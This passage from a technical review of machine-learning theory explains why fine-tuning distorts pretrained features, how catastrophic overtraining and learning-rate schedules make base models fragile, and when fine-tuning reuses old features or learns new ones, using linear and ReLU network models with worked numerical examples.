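Those experiments tested networks on ten image datasets that differ from the fine-tuning data. One network learned to recognize animals from examples that included black bears and sloth bears, and was tested on brown bears and polar bears. Another learned from sketches and was tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with averages over six fine-tuning datasets and these ten test sets.

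| Method | In distribution, average | Out of distribution, average | Sketches to other images | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Output layer first, then all | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Training only the output layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, closely resemble the fine-tuning data. This fits the theory, which requires a large shift. The theory also requires good pretrained features. With a pretrained network that was 10 per cent worse on ImageNet, full fine-tuning did better on the animal task even out of distribution, with 71 per cent accuracy compared with 66 per cent for training only the output layer.

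Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3 per cent accuracy, against 67.1 per cent for training the output layer alone.

The direct measurements of distortion fit the theory less well. On the animal task, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts this order, but in the linear model features in unseen directions don't move at all, whereas here the features of shifted images moved almost 90 per cent as far as those of in-distribution images. Training the output layer first made both distances roughly twenty times smaller, so the measurements support this remedy better than they support the exact mechanism.

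Supervised fine-tuning of a chatbot usually keeps the pretrained output layer, so $\varphi$ should be small from the start. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect this kind of damage. Language models still forget during fine-tuning, but explaining that requires other linear models.

### Depth and task overlap

Freezing the early layers protects pretrained features from a new output layer, but it can also make the new task impossible to learn. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) shows this for a deep linear network with a single output, pretrained from very small weights. After pretraining, the first layer holds just one feature, the pretrained function $\theta_S\cdot x$. If that layer is frozen, fine-tuning can only produce a multiple of this function, however much data it gets. For example, a network pretrained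 on $x_1+x_2$ cannot learn $x_1-x_2$. Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that pretraining has already found all the features the new task needs. Shachaf and colleagues suggest pretraining on several tasks, or from larger initial weights, so that the first layer keeps more than one feature.

They also solve the case where every layer trains. For a network of $L$ layers whose weights were balanced before pretraining, the fine-tuned function $\beta\cdot x$ satisfies

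$$\beta = P_\parallel\theta_T + \left(\frac{\|\beta\|}{\|\theta_S\|}\right)^{\frac{L-1}{L}} P_\perp\theta_S.$$

With $L=1$ this is the single-layer formula. With more layers, fine-tuning also rescales the part of the pretrained function that the new data doesn't constrain. For example, the earlier network starts from $x_1+x_2$ and trains on $(1,0)$ with answer 2. Its final coefficients are $(2,1)$ with one layer, $(2,1.30)$ with two and $(2,1.45)$ with three, and they approach $(2,2)$ as the number of layers grows. If the true new function is $2x_1+2x_2$, depth helps, and an infinitely deep network learns the whole function from one example. If the true function is $2x_1+x_2$, the single layer is right and each added layer increases the error.

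The distance between the two tasks, $\|\theta_T-\theta_S\|$, is thus a poor guide to whether fine-tuning will work. Even for one layer, only the part of the difference that the training data does not cover contributes to the error, weighted by how much test inputs vary in that direction. Shachaf and colleagues built a bound from these two factors and compared it with the actual errors of a model trained on one pair of handwritten digits and fine-tuned on another. With 15 training examples, the bound accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the results, while the distance alone accounted for 68 per cent.

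Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, had already calculated when one task helps another, though for two tasks learned at the same time. Their network has shared inputs and separate outputs for each task, and the training answers contain noise. The noise completely hides any task below a certain strength. With half as many outputs as inputs, this threshold is 0.84 in units of the noise, so a task of strength 0.8 is impossible to learn alone. Adding a second task of strength 3 that uses exactly the same input feature combines the two into a single component of strength $\sqrt{0.8^2+3^2}\approx3.1$. Doubling the number of outputs raises the threshold only to 1, so the network can now learn the weak task's feature.

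The benefit depends on the strengths of the two tasks and the overlap of their input features, not on how the outputs use those features. A task that is already strong gains little, and a second task interferes with it unless the overlap is very high. Lampinen and Ganguli saw the same pattern in nonlinear networks. For fine-tuning, the result gives an idea of which old and new tasks are compatible, but it can't describe forgetting because neither task is trained first.

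### The balance between the layers

In the earlier two-weight network, the balance between the layers decided whether the feature changed during training. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved two-layer linear networks exactly for a range of such balances. They start from weights with

$$W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top = \lambda I,$$

where $W_1$ is the input layer, $W_2$ the output layer and $I$ the identity matrix. Gradient flow preserves $\lambda$. Training is rich near $\lambda=0$. In networks with as many outputs as inputs, it becomes lazy when $\lambda$ is very large in either direction.

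With inputs of equal variance, the final function is the same for every $\lambda$, but the weights differ. For a component of strength 1, $\lambda=0$ gives both layers a squared weight of 1, while $\lambda=10$ gives the output layer 10.1 and the input layer 0.1. Dominé and colleagues pretrained networks, rebalanced them to different values of $\lambda$, and fine-tuned them on new data. Networks with larger values consistently learned faster and better. They attribute this to the small input weights keeping the structure of the old task while the large output weights stay generic. However, training on a second task could still overwrite the first at every value of $\lambda$ they considered.

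Balance also determines how much fine-tuning distorts the features in Kumar's example. If $b$ starts at $(3,3)$ instead of $(1,1)$, with $v=0$ as before, the network still computes zero initially, but its output at the unseen input after fine-tuning is 0.994. If $b$ starts at $(0.3,0.3)$, that output is only 0.293. Large features need only a small change in $v$, so they hardly move. A large input layer is therefore the safe choice here, whereas Dominé and colleagues favour a large output layer. But they measured how well a network with a trained output layer learns new data, while the example shows how fine-tuning with a new output layer affects the output at unseen inputs.

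*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) studies how forgetting changes in a very wide two-layer linear network as feature learning increases from the lazy case. The first-order correction to forgetting is zero, so a small amount of feature learning changes forgetting only in proportion to the square of that amount.

### Can a base model have too much pretraining?

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer pretraining can improve a base model yet make it perform worse after fine-tuning. This differs from all the models above, where a better base model seems to be a better starting point. The researchers fine-tuned intermediate versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions, tuning the learning rate separately for each version. The base model improved steadily up to its full 3 trillion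 tokens of pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 per cent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It fell to the level of models with half the pretraining. The researchers call this effect catastrophic overtraining, and it did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

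Their theory uses staged learning in a two-layer linear network, where longer pretraining adds weaker and weaker components. Fine-tuning changes the strengths of the components the network has learned and leaves the rest at zero. Suppose the pretraining task has two components of strengths 4 and 1, and the fine-tuning task needs the same components at strengths 5 and 3. The errors below are sums of squared differences.

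| Components learned in pretraining | Pretraining error before fine-tuning | Pretraining error after | Fine-tuning error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Learning the second component improves the base model by 1 unit, but fine-tuning then does 4 more units of damage. In general, learning a component of pretraining strength $\sigma^{\text{pre}}$ improves the base model by $(\sigma^{\text{pre}})^2$, and fine-tuning it to strength $\sigma^{\text{ft}}$ does $(\sigma^{\text{ft}}-\sigma^{\text{pre}})^2$ of damage. Longer pretraining therefore does net harm when fine-tuning more than doubles the strength of the components that the extra pretraining adds.

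A penalty on moving away from the pretrained function limits the harm but can raise the fine-tuning error. If the penalty has the same weight as the fine-tuning loss, the pretraining error after fine-tuning is 1.25 whether the network learned one component or both. For the network that learned both, the penalty also raises the fine-tuning error from 0 to 1.25.

The last column of the table shows a weakness in the argument. The briefly pretrained network forgets less because it fails to learn the new task. OLMo-1B got worse at the fine-tuning task itself, instruction following, which this calculation doesn't explain. The protection against forgetting is also temporary, because real weights are never exactly zero. A component that starts at 0.01 with a target of 3 is half learned after 0.95 units of time.

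A second calculation in the same paper avoids these problems by adding random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning them. Each layer multiplies the noise in the other, so a network with more learned components amplifies noise more. With noise of variance $\gamma^2$ in $d\times d$ weight matrices, learning a component of strength $\sigma$ changes the error by about $(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\sigma$, which increases the error when $\sigma$ is below $2d\gamma^2$. Springer and colleagues saw the same pattern in small language models, where a given amount of noise did more harm after pretraining on more tokens.

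### Token count or learning rate?

Springer and colleagues acknowledge a confound in the OLMo comparison. Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining proceeds, so the later versions had also trained at lower rates. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the falling learning rate contributes more to the model's fragility than the number of tokens does.

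The argument uses sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. On the loss $\tfrac12h\theta^2$, which has curvature $h$, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds $2/h$. So a network training at rate 0.1 can't settle where the curvature is above 20. At rate 0.01 the limit is 200, so lowering the rate lets the network move into sharper regions, where the same fine-tuning step does more damage. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* finds that the rise in pretraining loss depends on the sharpness along the direction of fine-tuning times the squared distance moved. Moving 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.1 at curvature 20 and by 1 at curvature 200.

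The best evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Sharpness stayed flat as the model trained on more tokens, then rose steeply when the learning rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

A higher learning rate during fine-tuning can also cause more forgetting. Rofin and colleagues found this in four models with a billion parameters each, even when the models reached the same training loss. Each step moves the features roughly in proportion to its length, but longer steps reduce the loss less per unit of length. For example, if the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\theta$ starts at 1, a step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095 and a step of length 1 lowers it by 0.5, which is about half as much per unit.

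Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with different learning rate schedules, including a constant rate. The constant-rate models had a worse pretraining loss but scored higher after fine-tuning than the best model with a falling rate, by 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 at 8 billion. The advantage was 0.7 points for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Schedules with a falling rate produced two to three times the sharpness of a constant rate.

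These gains are small and don't show that the token count is harmless. Springer and colleagues had removed the confound in models of 15 to 90 million parameters by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, and longer runs still produced more sensitive models. However, longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the explanations. Rofin and colleagues estimate sharpness by adding noise to the weights, much as Springer and colleagues measure sensitivity. Both groups therefore agree that fragile base models forget more, but they disagree about what makes the models fragile.

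Other results on OLMo fit either account. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning on mathematics problems less stable. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), gradually changing from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss reduced the harm from overtraining, and so did mixing in pretraining examples throughout. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found much less forgetting when pretraining examples were mixed in. The base model's fragility is not the whole cause, since the same base model forgets less when its fine-tuning data includes pretraining examples.

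### What a single output hides

Dense linear networks with one output can show that fine-tuning weakens an old function, but they have no bias toward particular features. If the pretrained function in the depth formula of Shachaf and colleagues shrinks to zero, the network is effectively training from scratch, and it ends at $P_\parallel\theta_T$ for any finite number of layers. This is the smallest weight vector that fits the data. Ordinary linear regression started from zero, which is completely lazy, finds the same vector, so the lazy and rich solutions are the same.

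Suppose the true function is $x_1$ and the only training example is $(2,1)$ with answer 2. A dense linear network ends at the weights $(0.8, 0.4)$ in both the lazy and rich regimes, although $(1,0)$ fits equally well with a single feature. Rich training in a diagonal linear network, where each input has its own chain of weights, favours $(1,0)$. Pretraining changes the dense network's result only by adding a rescaled copy of the part of the old function that the new data doesn't constrain, so the dense network can't keep one unused feature and discard another.

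Having several outputs restores some of this structure, as the separate components in the work of Springer and Dominé show, but the network is still linear in its input. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026) studies a nonlinear model, a simplified version of attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different tokens. It derives the fine-tuned model's loss on the original pretraining task, which gives a way to calculate forgetting.

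## When does fine-tuning reuse old features, and when does it learn new ones?

In a diagonal linear network, each input component has its own chain of weights and acts as a separate feature, so fine-tuning can strengthen one feature and leave another alone. The dense linear networks that explain feature distortion lack this separation. Anguita and colleagues use two layers, with two parallel pathways for each component $x_d$:

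$$f(x)=\sum_d \beta_d x_d,\qquad \beta_d = v_d^+w_d^+ - v_d^-w_d^-.$$

The $w$'s are first-layer weights and the $v$'s are output weights. Both pathways start with the same weights, so their outputs cancel and the network initially computes zero. The gradients are nonzero, so training can still begin.

With fewer training examples than input components, infinitely many coefficient vectors $\beta$ fit the data. For this architecture, gradient flow converges to the one that minimizes a known penalty. The penalty is implicit because it is not part of the loss. When the starting weights are large, the penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients, which spreads the solution over many features. When they are very small, it is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours solutions with few features.

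Pretraining changes the weights that fine-tuning starts from, so it also changes the penalty. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) derives the new penalty for networks whose weights were infinitesimally small before pretraining. Anguita and colleagues extended this result to networks whose weights were of any size before pretraining.

### How pretraining sets the price of each feature

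In both papers, pretraining runs until the training error is zero, and a reset follows. It replaces both first-layer weights of each component by their sum, $w_d^++w_d^-$, and every output weight by the same constant $\gamma$. The pathways cancel again, so the network computes zero, and only the first-layer weights still carry information from pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains both layers until the network fits the new data exactly. Of all the vectors $\beta$ that fit, it ends at the one with the smallest total $\sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d)$, where

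$$q_k(z)=\frac z2\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{2z}{\sqrt k}\right)-\frac{\sqrt{k+4z^2}-\sqrt k}{4},$$

$$\sqrt{k_d}=2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta_d^{\text{pre}}/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2.$$

Here $\beta_d^{\text{pre}}$ is the coefficient that pretraining gave to feature $d$. Before pretraining, each component of the network has first-layer weight $w$ and output weight $v$. These weights have scale $c=w^2+v^2$ and balance $\lambda=(w^2-v^2)/c$. The balance ranges from $-1$, when all the weight is in the output layer, to $1$, when all of it is in the first layer.

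With $c=0.005$, balanced layers ($\lambda=0$) and $\gamma=0$, a feature that pretraining brought to strength 1 has $\sqrt k\approx2.01$, and an unused one has $\sqrt k=0.02$. The penalty for a fine-tuning coefficient of 1 is about 0.23 on the old feature and 2.15 on the unused one. Fine-tuning therefore uses the old feature wherever the data allow it.

The shape of the penalty also depends on $k$. For coefficients well below $\sqrt k/2$, it is approximately quadratic, close to $z^2/(2\sqrt k)$. Well above that, it is nearly proportional to $|z|$, apart from a logarithm. Suppose the only fine-tuning example is $(2,1)$ with answer 2. If neither feature is pretrained, the network ends at the coefficients $(0.97, 0.07)$, close to the sparse solution $(1,0)$. If both are pretrained to strength 1, it ends at $(0.81, 0.38)$, close to the $(0.8, 0.4)$ of lazy training. In this setting, the network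 learns few new features but spreads the answer over the old ones, even if the new task needs only one.

### Four regimes

Changing the scale and balance before pretraining gives other combinations. In the table, $\gamma=0$ and the pretrained strength is 1 throughout. Both features are old in the fourth column. In the last column, the first feature is old, the second is new, and the training example is $(1,2)$ with answer 1.

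| Before pretraining | Cost of coefficient 1, old feature | Cost, new feature | Two old features | One old, one new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0.005$, $\lambda=0$ | 0.23 | 2.15 | (0.81, 0.38) | (0.95, 0.03) |
| $c=0.005$, $\lambda=-0.99$ | 2.15 | 4.45 | (0.97, 0.07) | (0.39, 0.30) |
| $c=0.005$, limit $\lambda\to-1$ | equal | equal | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| $c=100$, $\lambda=0$ | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | (0.80, 0.40) | (0.20, 0.40) |

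The network in the top row is close to what Anguita and colleagues call the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime, with strong reuse of old features and no selection among them. The limit $\lambda\to-1$ is the rich, pretraining-independent regime, which selects features regardless of whether they were learned in pretraining. With large initial weights, the network is lazy and pretraining-independent, so it makes no use of pretraining. The network with $\lambda=-0.99$ lies in between, in the rich, pretraining-dependent regime. It is biased toward old features, though less strongly than the top-row network, and selects a few of them. Lippl and Lindsey had found this combination earlier and named it nested feature selection.

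No setting gives full reuse and full selection together. Anguita and colleagues measure selection by the percentage rise in the penalty when a coefficient grows by 1 per cent, which is 1 for a fully sparse penalty and 2 for a quadratic one. They measure reuse by the percentage change in the penalty when the pretrained strength grows by 1 per cent, which lies between 0 and $-1$. They prove that the sum of the two numbers is always between 1 and 2, so a fully sparse penalty can't depend on pretraining. In the example, the two numbers for the old feature are 1.89 and $-0.88$ with balanced layers, and 1.23 and $-0.23$ with $\lambda=-0.99$.

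Anguita and colleagues attribute the effect of a negative $\lambda$ to the first layer staying comparatively small even after pretraining. In the example, the cause seems instead to be cancellation between the two pathways. With $\lambda=-0.99$, pretraining leaves the first-layer weights of the old feature at 0.75 in one pathway and $-0.65$ in the other, and neither is small. The reset adds them, and their small sum, 0.10, brings $\sqrt k$ down to 0.02. With balanced layers the weights are 1.00 and 0.0025, so almost nothing cancels. At small scales the benefit of an unbalanced start therefore depends on a reset step that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have, and experiments would have to test whether the benefit exists in real networks.

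### From the penalty to the test error

The penalty determines the fine-tuned network for a given dataset. To get the average error over random datasets, Anguita and colleagues use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. They let the number of inputs and the number of examples grow together at a fixed ratio $\alpha$ of examples to inputs. In this limit the mistakes in all the other coefficients act on each coefficient like random noise, so the problem splits into many one-dimensional ones:

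$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_\beta\left\{\frac{(\beta^\ast+\eta-\beta)^2}{2\theta}+q_k(\beta)\right\},\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\,p/\alpha).$$

Here $\beta^\ast$ is the true coefficient and $p$ is the mean squared error per coefficient. The error and the effective penalty strength $\theta$ each appear in their own formulas, so both have to be solved for numerically. The replica method is not rigorous, but its predictions agreed with the results of training networks with 5,000 inputs.

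The best regime depends on how much the new task overlaps with the old one. If the new task uses exactly the old features, the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime has the lowest error. If it uses none of them, the best setting is close to the rich, pretraining-independent regime. The intermediate regime is best when the new task needs a small subset of the old features, for example when pretraining used 10 per cent of the inputs and fine-tuning uses 1 per cent, all of which pretraining also used.

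These results assume that pretraining recovered its target function exactly. If there was too little pretraining data for that, a negative $\lambda$ can lower the error even at full overlap, because fine-tuning is then freer to correct what pretraining got wrong.

### Tests on image networks and modular arithmetic

To reach the intermediate regime, Lippl and Lindsey tried multiplying all the weights by a constant after pretraining. They pretrained ResNet-18, a convolutional image network, on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image dataset and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. A constant below 1 improved accuracy after fine-tuning. In vision transformers, scaling the weights either up or down reduced accuracy.

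To test for nested feature selection, Lippl and Lindsey measured how many dimensions the network's internal representation effectively used before and after fine-tuning, and how many the two representations shared. Under nested feature selection, the fine-tuned network should use fewer dimensions, nearly all of which it already used before. ResNets showed this pattern only after rescaling, while the transformers showed it without rescaling. Lippl and Lindsey conclude that the transformers were already in the nested feature selection regime. This fits the data, but they acknowledge that their theory can't predict which architecture needs rescaling.

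Anguita and colleagues changed the weights before pretraining instead. In the same ResNet task, they multiplied the early layers by a factor $\kappa$, with values below 1 standing in for a negative $\lambda$. Small values improved accuracy after fine-tuning, but the order among the different values of $\kappa$ was inconsistent and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Larger weights throughout the network made fine-tuning worse, as the theory predicts. A smaller output layer at the start of fine-tuning helped at intermediate sample sizes. A small $\kappa$ also helped with a 60/40 split of the classes and with photographs of house numbers as the new task, though the benefit was slightly weaker with the Adam optimizer.

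They also trained transformers with a single hidden layer on modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a modulus. Pretraining ran for a million steps on addition and multiplication with the moduli 33, 145 and 194. Fine-tuning ran for 32,000 steps on one of nine moduli: the three old ones, three that shared prime factors with them (55, 87 and 97), and three with only new prime factors (49, 127 and 169). Over 25 random seeds, a smaller initial embedding layer, which turns the input numbers into vectors, generally gave a lower validation error. The moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder.

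These experiments support the claim that the scale of the weights before pretraining still affects fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence for the four regimes. Nobody knows which features two CIFAR classes share, so the experiments could not vary overlap and sparsity separately.

### What pretraining adds to the kernel of a wide network

Dense networks can build a feature along any direction, whereas a diagonal network's features are fixed in advance as the components of its input. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) analyzes dense networks in the limit of infinitely many neurons, using a scaling in which the features still change. A richness parameter $\gamma$ divides the output, so at larger $\gamma$ the neurons must change more to produce the same output. In the limit, the neurons become statistically independent, so the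 analysis reduces to a mean-field theory, which tracks the probability distribution of a single neuron through pretraining and fine-tuning. In a two-layer network, that distribution at the end of pretraining contains everything that fine-tuning inherits.

For linear networks with Gaussian inputs, the theory gives explicit formulas. Let $u$ be the direction of the pretraining target function, scaled to length 1. After pretraining on unlimited data, the kernel of the hidden features is, up to a constant factor,

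$$K(x,x') = x\cdot x' + \chi\,(u\cdot x)(u\cdot x'),\qquad \chi=\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}-1.$$

Pretraining has added a spike, a single direction along which the kernel is larger by a factor $1+\chi$. Lauditi and colleagues then freeze the features and train only the output layer on the new task, which is kernel regression with this kernel. Let $\nu<1$ be the number of fine-tuning examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let the task overlap $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between the old and new target functions. Their test loss simplifies to

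$$\mathcal L=(1-\nu)\left(1-\alpha^2\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+\chi\nu)^2}\right)\right),$$

in units where always answering zero gives a loss of 1. With half as many examples as dimensions and $\chi=1$, which corresponds to $\gamma\approx1.7$, the loss is 0.22 at full overlap and 0.43 at an overlap of 0.5. Without pretraining it is 0.5. Halving the overlap removes three quarters of the benefit, because the overlap enters as a square.

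The loss never exceeds $1-\nu$, its value without pretraining. Even a completely unrelated pretraining task doesn't raise the loss here, because the kernel keeps its original size in all the other directions.

### When pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Negative transfer means that a pretrained network does worse on the new task than one trained from scratch. Lauditi and colleagues trace it to limited pretraining data, which adds sampling noise to the spike so that it no longer points along the true function. Their illustrations use coefficients that describe a single tilted spike. With half as many pretraining examples as dimensions, and the two tasks and all other numbers unchanged, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.41.

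The benefit is smaller here, but this is not yet negative transfer. Lauditi and colleagues write that the loss can exceed the baseline for some values of the coefficients, which their theory does not determine. A single tilted spike can't raise the loss above the baseline, because it only adds to the kernel.

Harm clearly does occur in the limit of extremely rich pretraining, where the spike is all that remains of the kernel. If $\nu_1\le1$ is the ratio of pretraining examples to dimensions, and the new target function is unrelated to the sampling noise, the loss becomes

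$$\mathcal L = 1-\nu_1\alpha^2.$$

The amount of fine-tuning data no longer matters, because the network has one feature left and can only adjust its strength. For example, if the old and new tasks are identical and pretraining used 0.5 examples per dimension, the loss is 0.5 however much data fine-tuning adds. A network trained from scratch reaches a loss of 0.2 with 0.8 examples per dimension.

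The two formulas give different results for very rich pretraining on plentiful data. At an overlap of 0.5 and $\nu=0.5$, the first approaches 0.375 as $\chi$ grows, while the second gives 0.75. In the first, the kernel in the other directions is tiny compared with the spike, but fine-tuning still learns those directions if run to convergence. In the second, the kernel in those directions is exactly zero, so fine-tuning cannot learn them. Negative transfer therefore occurs in this linear model only if pretraining reduces the kernel in the other directions to zero, or if fine-tuning stops before it has learned them.

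Lauditi and colleagues simulated transfer in nonlinear networks with 20,000 hidden ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Pretraining on a linear function lowered the test loss on its square when only 100 examples of the square were available. Pretraining on a polynomial of degree five didn't help with one of degree two, even though their directions had an overlap of 0.8. Lauditi and colleagues attribute this to rapidly varying features that are unnecessary for the simpler task. On CIFAR-10, pretraining on 10,000 images of two classes helped with 200 images of two other classes at every richness they tried. In the transfer from the linear function to its square, richer fine-tuning made early learning faster but also caused more forgetting of the old task.

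### Keeping the pretrained function

The diagonal networks described so far discard the pretrained output before fine-tuning begins. Declèves and colleagues let fine-tuning of a diagonal network start from the pretrained coefficients $\beta^0$ themselves. When the two layers are almost perfectly balanced and the data contain no noise, fine-tuning minimizes, to leading order,

$$R(\beta)=\sum_{\text{unused }j}|\beta_j|+\sum_{\text{pretrained }i}\big(|\beta_i|-\mathrm{sign}(\beta_i^0)\,\beta_i\big).$$

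A pretrained feature incurs no penalty as long as it keeps its sign, whatever its new size. Reversing the sign incurs a penalty of $2|\beta_i|$, twice that of a new feature of the same strength.

Suppose pretraining left the coefficients $(1,0)$ and the only new example is $(1,2)$. If its answer is 1, fine-tuning keeps $(1,0)$ with no penalty. If its answer is $-1$, the solution $(-1,0)$ has a penalty of 2 and $(0,-0.5)$ has a penalty of 0.5, so fine-tuning drops the old feature and learns the new one. In the models with a reset, old signs have no such advantage. Anguita and colleagues built their reset partly to remove this advantage, which would have obscured the effect of overlap.

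The formula shows how much data a pretrained start can save. Let the new task have $s$ relevant features among $d$ inputs. Let $m$ of them be missing from pretraining or present with the wrong sign, and let pretraining also have left $f_0$ irrelevant features. Declèves and colleagues prove that without noise the number of examples needed to recover the true coefficients exactly is of the order of

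$$s+f_0+m\log d.$$

Only the features that fine-tuning has to find among all the inputs carry the factor $\log d$. With a million inputs, 100 relevant features and no irrelevant ones, the formula gives about 170 if five features are missing and about 1,480 if all of them are. The true numbers also depend on a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

With noisy data, fitting the training set exactly means fitting the noise, so fine-tuning has to stop early. In the limit that the paper studies, features enter the model one at a time. Each unused feature has a running total of its past gradients and enters when the total reaches 1 or $-1$. For a relevant feature with the wrong sign, the total has to change by twice as much. Declèves and colleagues prove that, with enough data, all the relevant features enter before any new irrelevant one. In one simulation with 300 inputs and 40 relevant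 features, the test loss reached its minimum after 33 steps along this path. By the end, the loss was more than 2,000 times that minimum, and the model was using 297 of the 300 inputs.

Irrelevant features from pretraining may remain after this procedure, since the penalty does not apply to them. The weighted Lasso, a standard statistical method that reduces the penalty on pretrained features instead of eliminating it, does remove them. In a simulation with 20 relevant features, it also handled missing features better than early-stopped fine-tuning, which recovered them reliably only when few were missing. Fine-tuning has the advantage of using the pretrained features without needing a list of them.

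### Learning one new feature without disturbing the others

In a nonlinear network, learning a new feature can damage the old ones. Boursier and Flammarion prove that a two-layer ReLU network can avoid this if the output weights learn much faster than the hidden ones. The target function is a sum of $m+1$ ReLU neurons,

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\max(0,\;w_i^\ast\cdot x).$$

Pretraining has already found the first $m$ directions $w_i^\ast$ exactly. The fine-tuned network has one more neuron, whose weight vector starts out tiny and points in a random direction. Fine-tuning must turn this vector towards $w_{m+1}^\ast$.

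In the theory, the output weights adjust instantly to their best values, while the hidden weights move by gradient flow. Each hidden weight vector then keeps its length and changes only its direction, at a speed inversely proportional to its squared length. A neuron of length 0.001 therefore turns a million times faster than one of length 1, all else being equal. In the limit where a new neuron's length goes to zero, the old neurons stay fixed while it learns.

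The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, perpendicular directions $w_i^\ast$ of length 1, and an input dimension $d$ of at least the order of $m^2$. Without the last condition, the new neuron might start in a region where it gets stuck at a wrong solution. Under these assumptions, the new neuron finds its target with on the order of $d$ examples, however many old features there are. Learning all the features from scratch takes at least on the order of $md$ examples.

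Boursier and Flammarion compared several methods in a simulation with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. The target had 10,500 hidden weights, more than the number of examples, but only 500 of them belonged to its new neuron. Ordinary fine-tuning, with one learning rate for all layers, fitted the training data almost perfectly but damaged the old features and had a high test loss. A model with only its output layer trained could not represent the new feature. Two methods worked well but needed more passes through the data. One gave the output layer a learning rate a thousand times higher than the hidden layer's, and the other penalized changes to the hidden weights.

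To counter feature distortion, Kumar and colleagues proposed training the output layer first and then all layers, but here this only delayed the damage. In Kumar's linear example, the first stage found the correct output weight. Here it can't, because a feature is missing and the output weights of the old neurons compensate for it. With 20 perpendicular old features, the best output weight for each is about 1.045 instead of 1. These weights must fall back to 1 as the network learns the new feature, and if all layers learn at the same rate, the old hidden weights change too. Even an old neuron whose direction still had a cosine of about 0.997 with the correct one could noticeably raise the test loss.

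Boursier and Flammarion also repeated the comparison on a 100-neuron network that had actually been pretrained, using a new task that combined ten of the 20 old features with one new one. The methods ranked similarly, but good performance took 8,000 examples and more training. Training the output layer first did less damage to the old features.

### Assumptions that real fine-tuning violates

All the formulas and guarantees in this section use squared error. They also differ in what they assume and in how firmly they are established:

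| Model | Inputs | Start of fine-tuning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal network with reset | Gaussian for the test error, any for the penalty | Output zero, first-layer weights partly kept | Penalty proved, test error from the replica method |
| Wide linear network | Gaussian, equal variance in all directions | Pretrained features, frozen | Derived from mean-field theory |
| Diagonal network without reset | Gaussian | Pretrained function kept | Proved for nearly balanced layers |
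| Two-layer ReLU network | Gaussian | Old neurons exact, new one tiny | Proved for perpendicular features |

Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to. The replica predictions matched the simulations, and the ReLU network simulations used random directions that were not exactly perpendicular. Resetting the output layer is also realistic when someone attaches a new classifier to a pretrained network. Supervised fine-tuning of a chatbot keeps the output layer, so the diagonal network without a reset has the more suitable starting point for that case.

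The squared error is a more serious problem. Most of these results describe the end of a run that fits its training data exactly. Language models train on log-probabilities, which have no such end point, and developers usually stop after a few passes through the data. The implicit penalties may still indicate which features fine-tuning will favour, but the formulas for the final coefficients no longer hold.

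Every exact result also relies on a known list of features, whether input components, directions or single neurons. In a language model, features arise over many layers and interact, and researchers don't have a complete list of them. They therefore can't measure the overlap between a pretraining corpus and a set of instructions, although the best regime depends on that overlap. Someone who downloads a pretrained model also can't choose the scale of its initial weights. They can only rescale the pretrained weights, give the layers different learning rates or penalize movement away from the pretrained values, and the experiments on vision transformers show that rescaling can do harm.

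## Why can a strong model outperform the weak one that labels its data?

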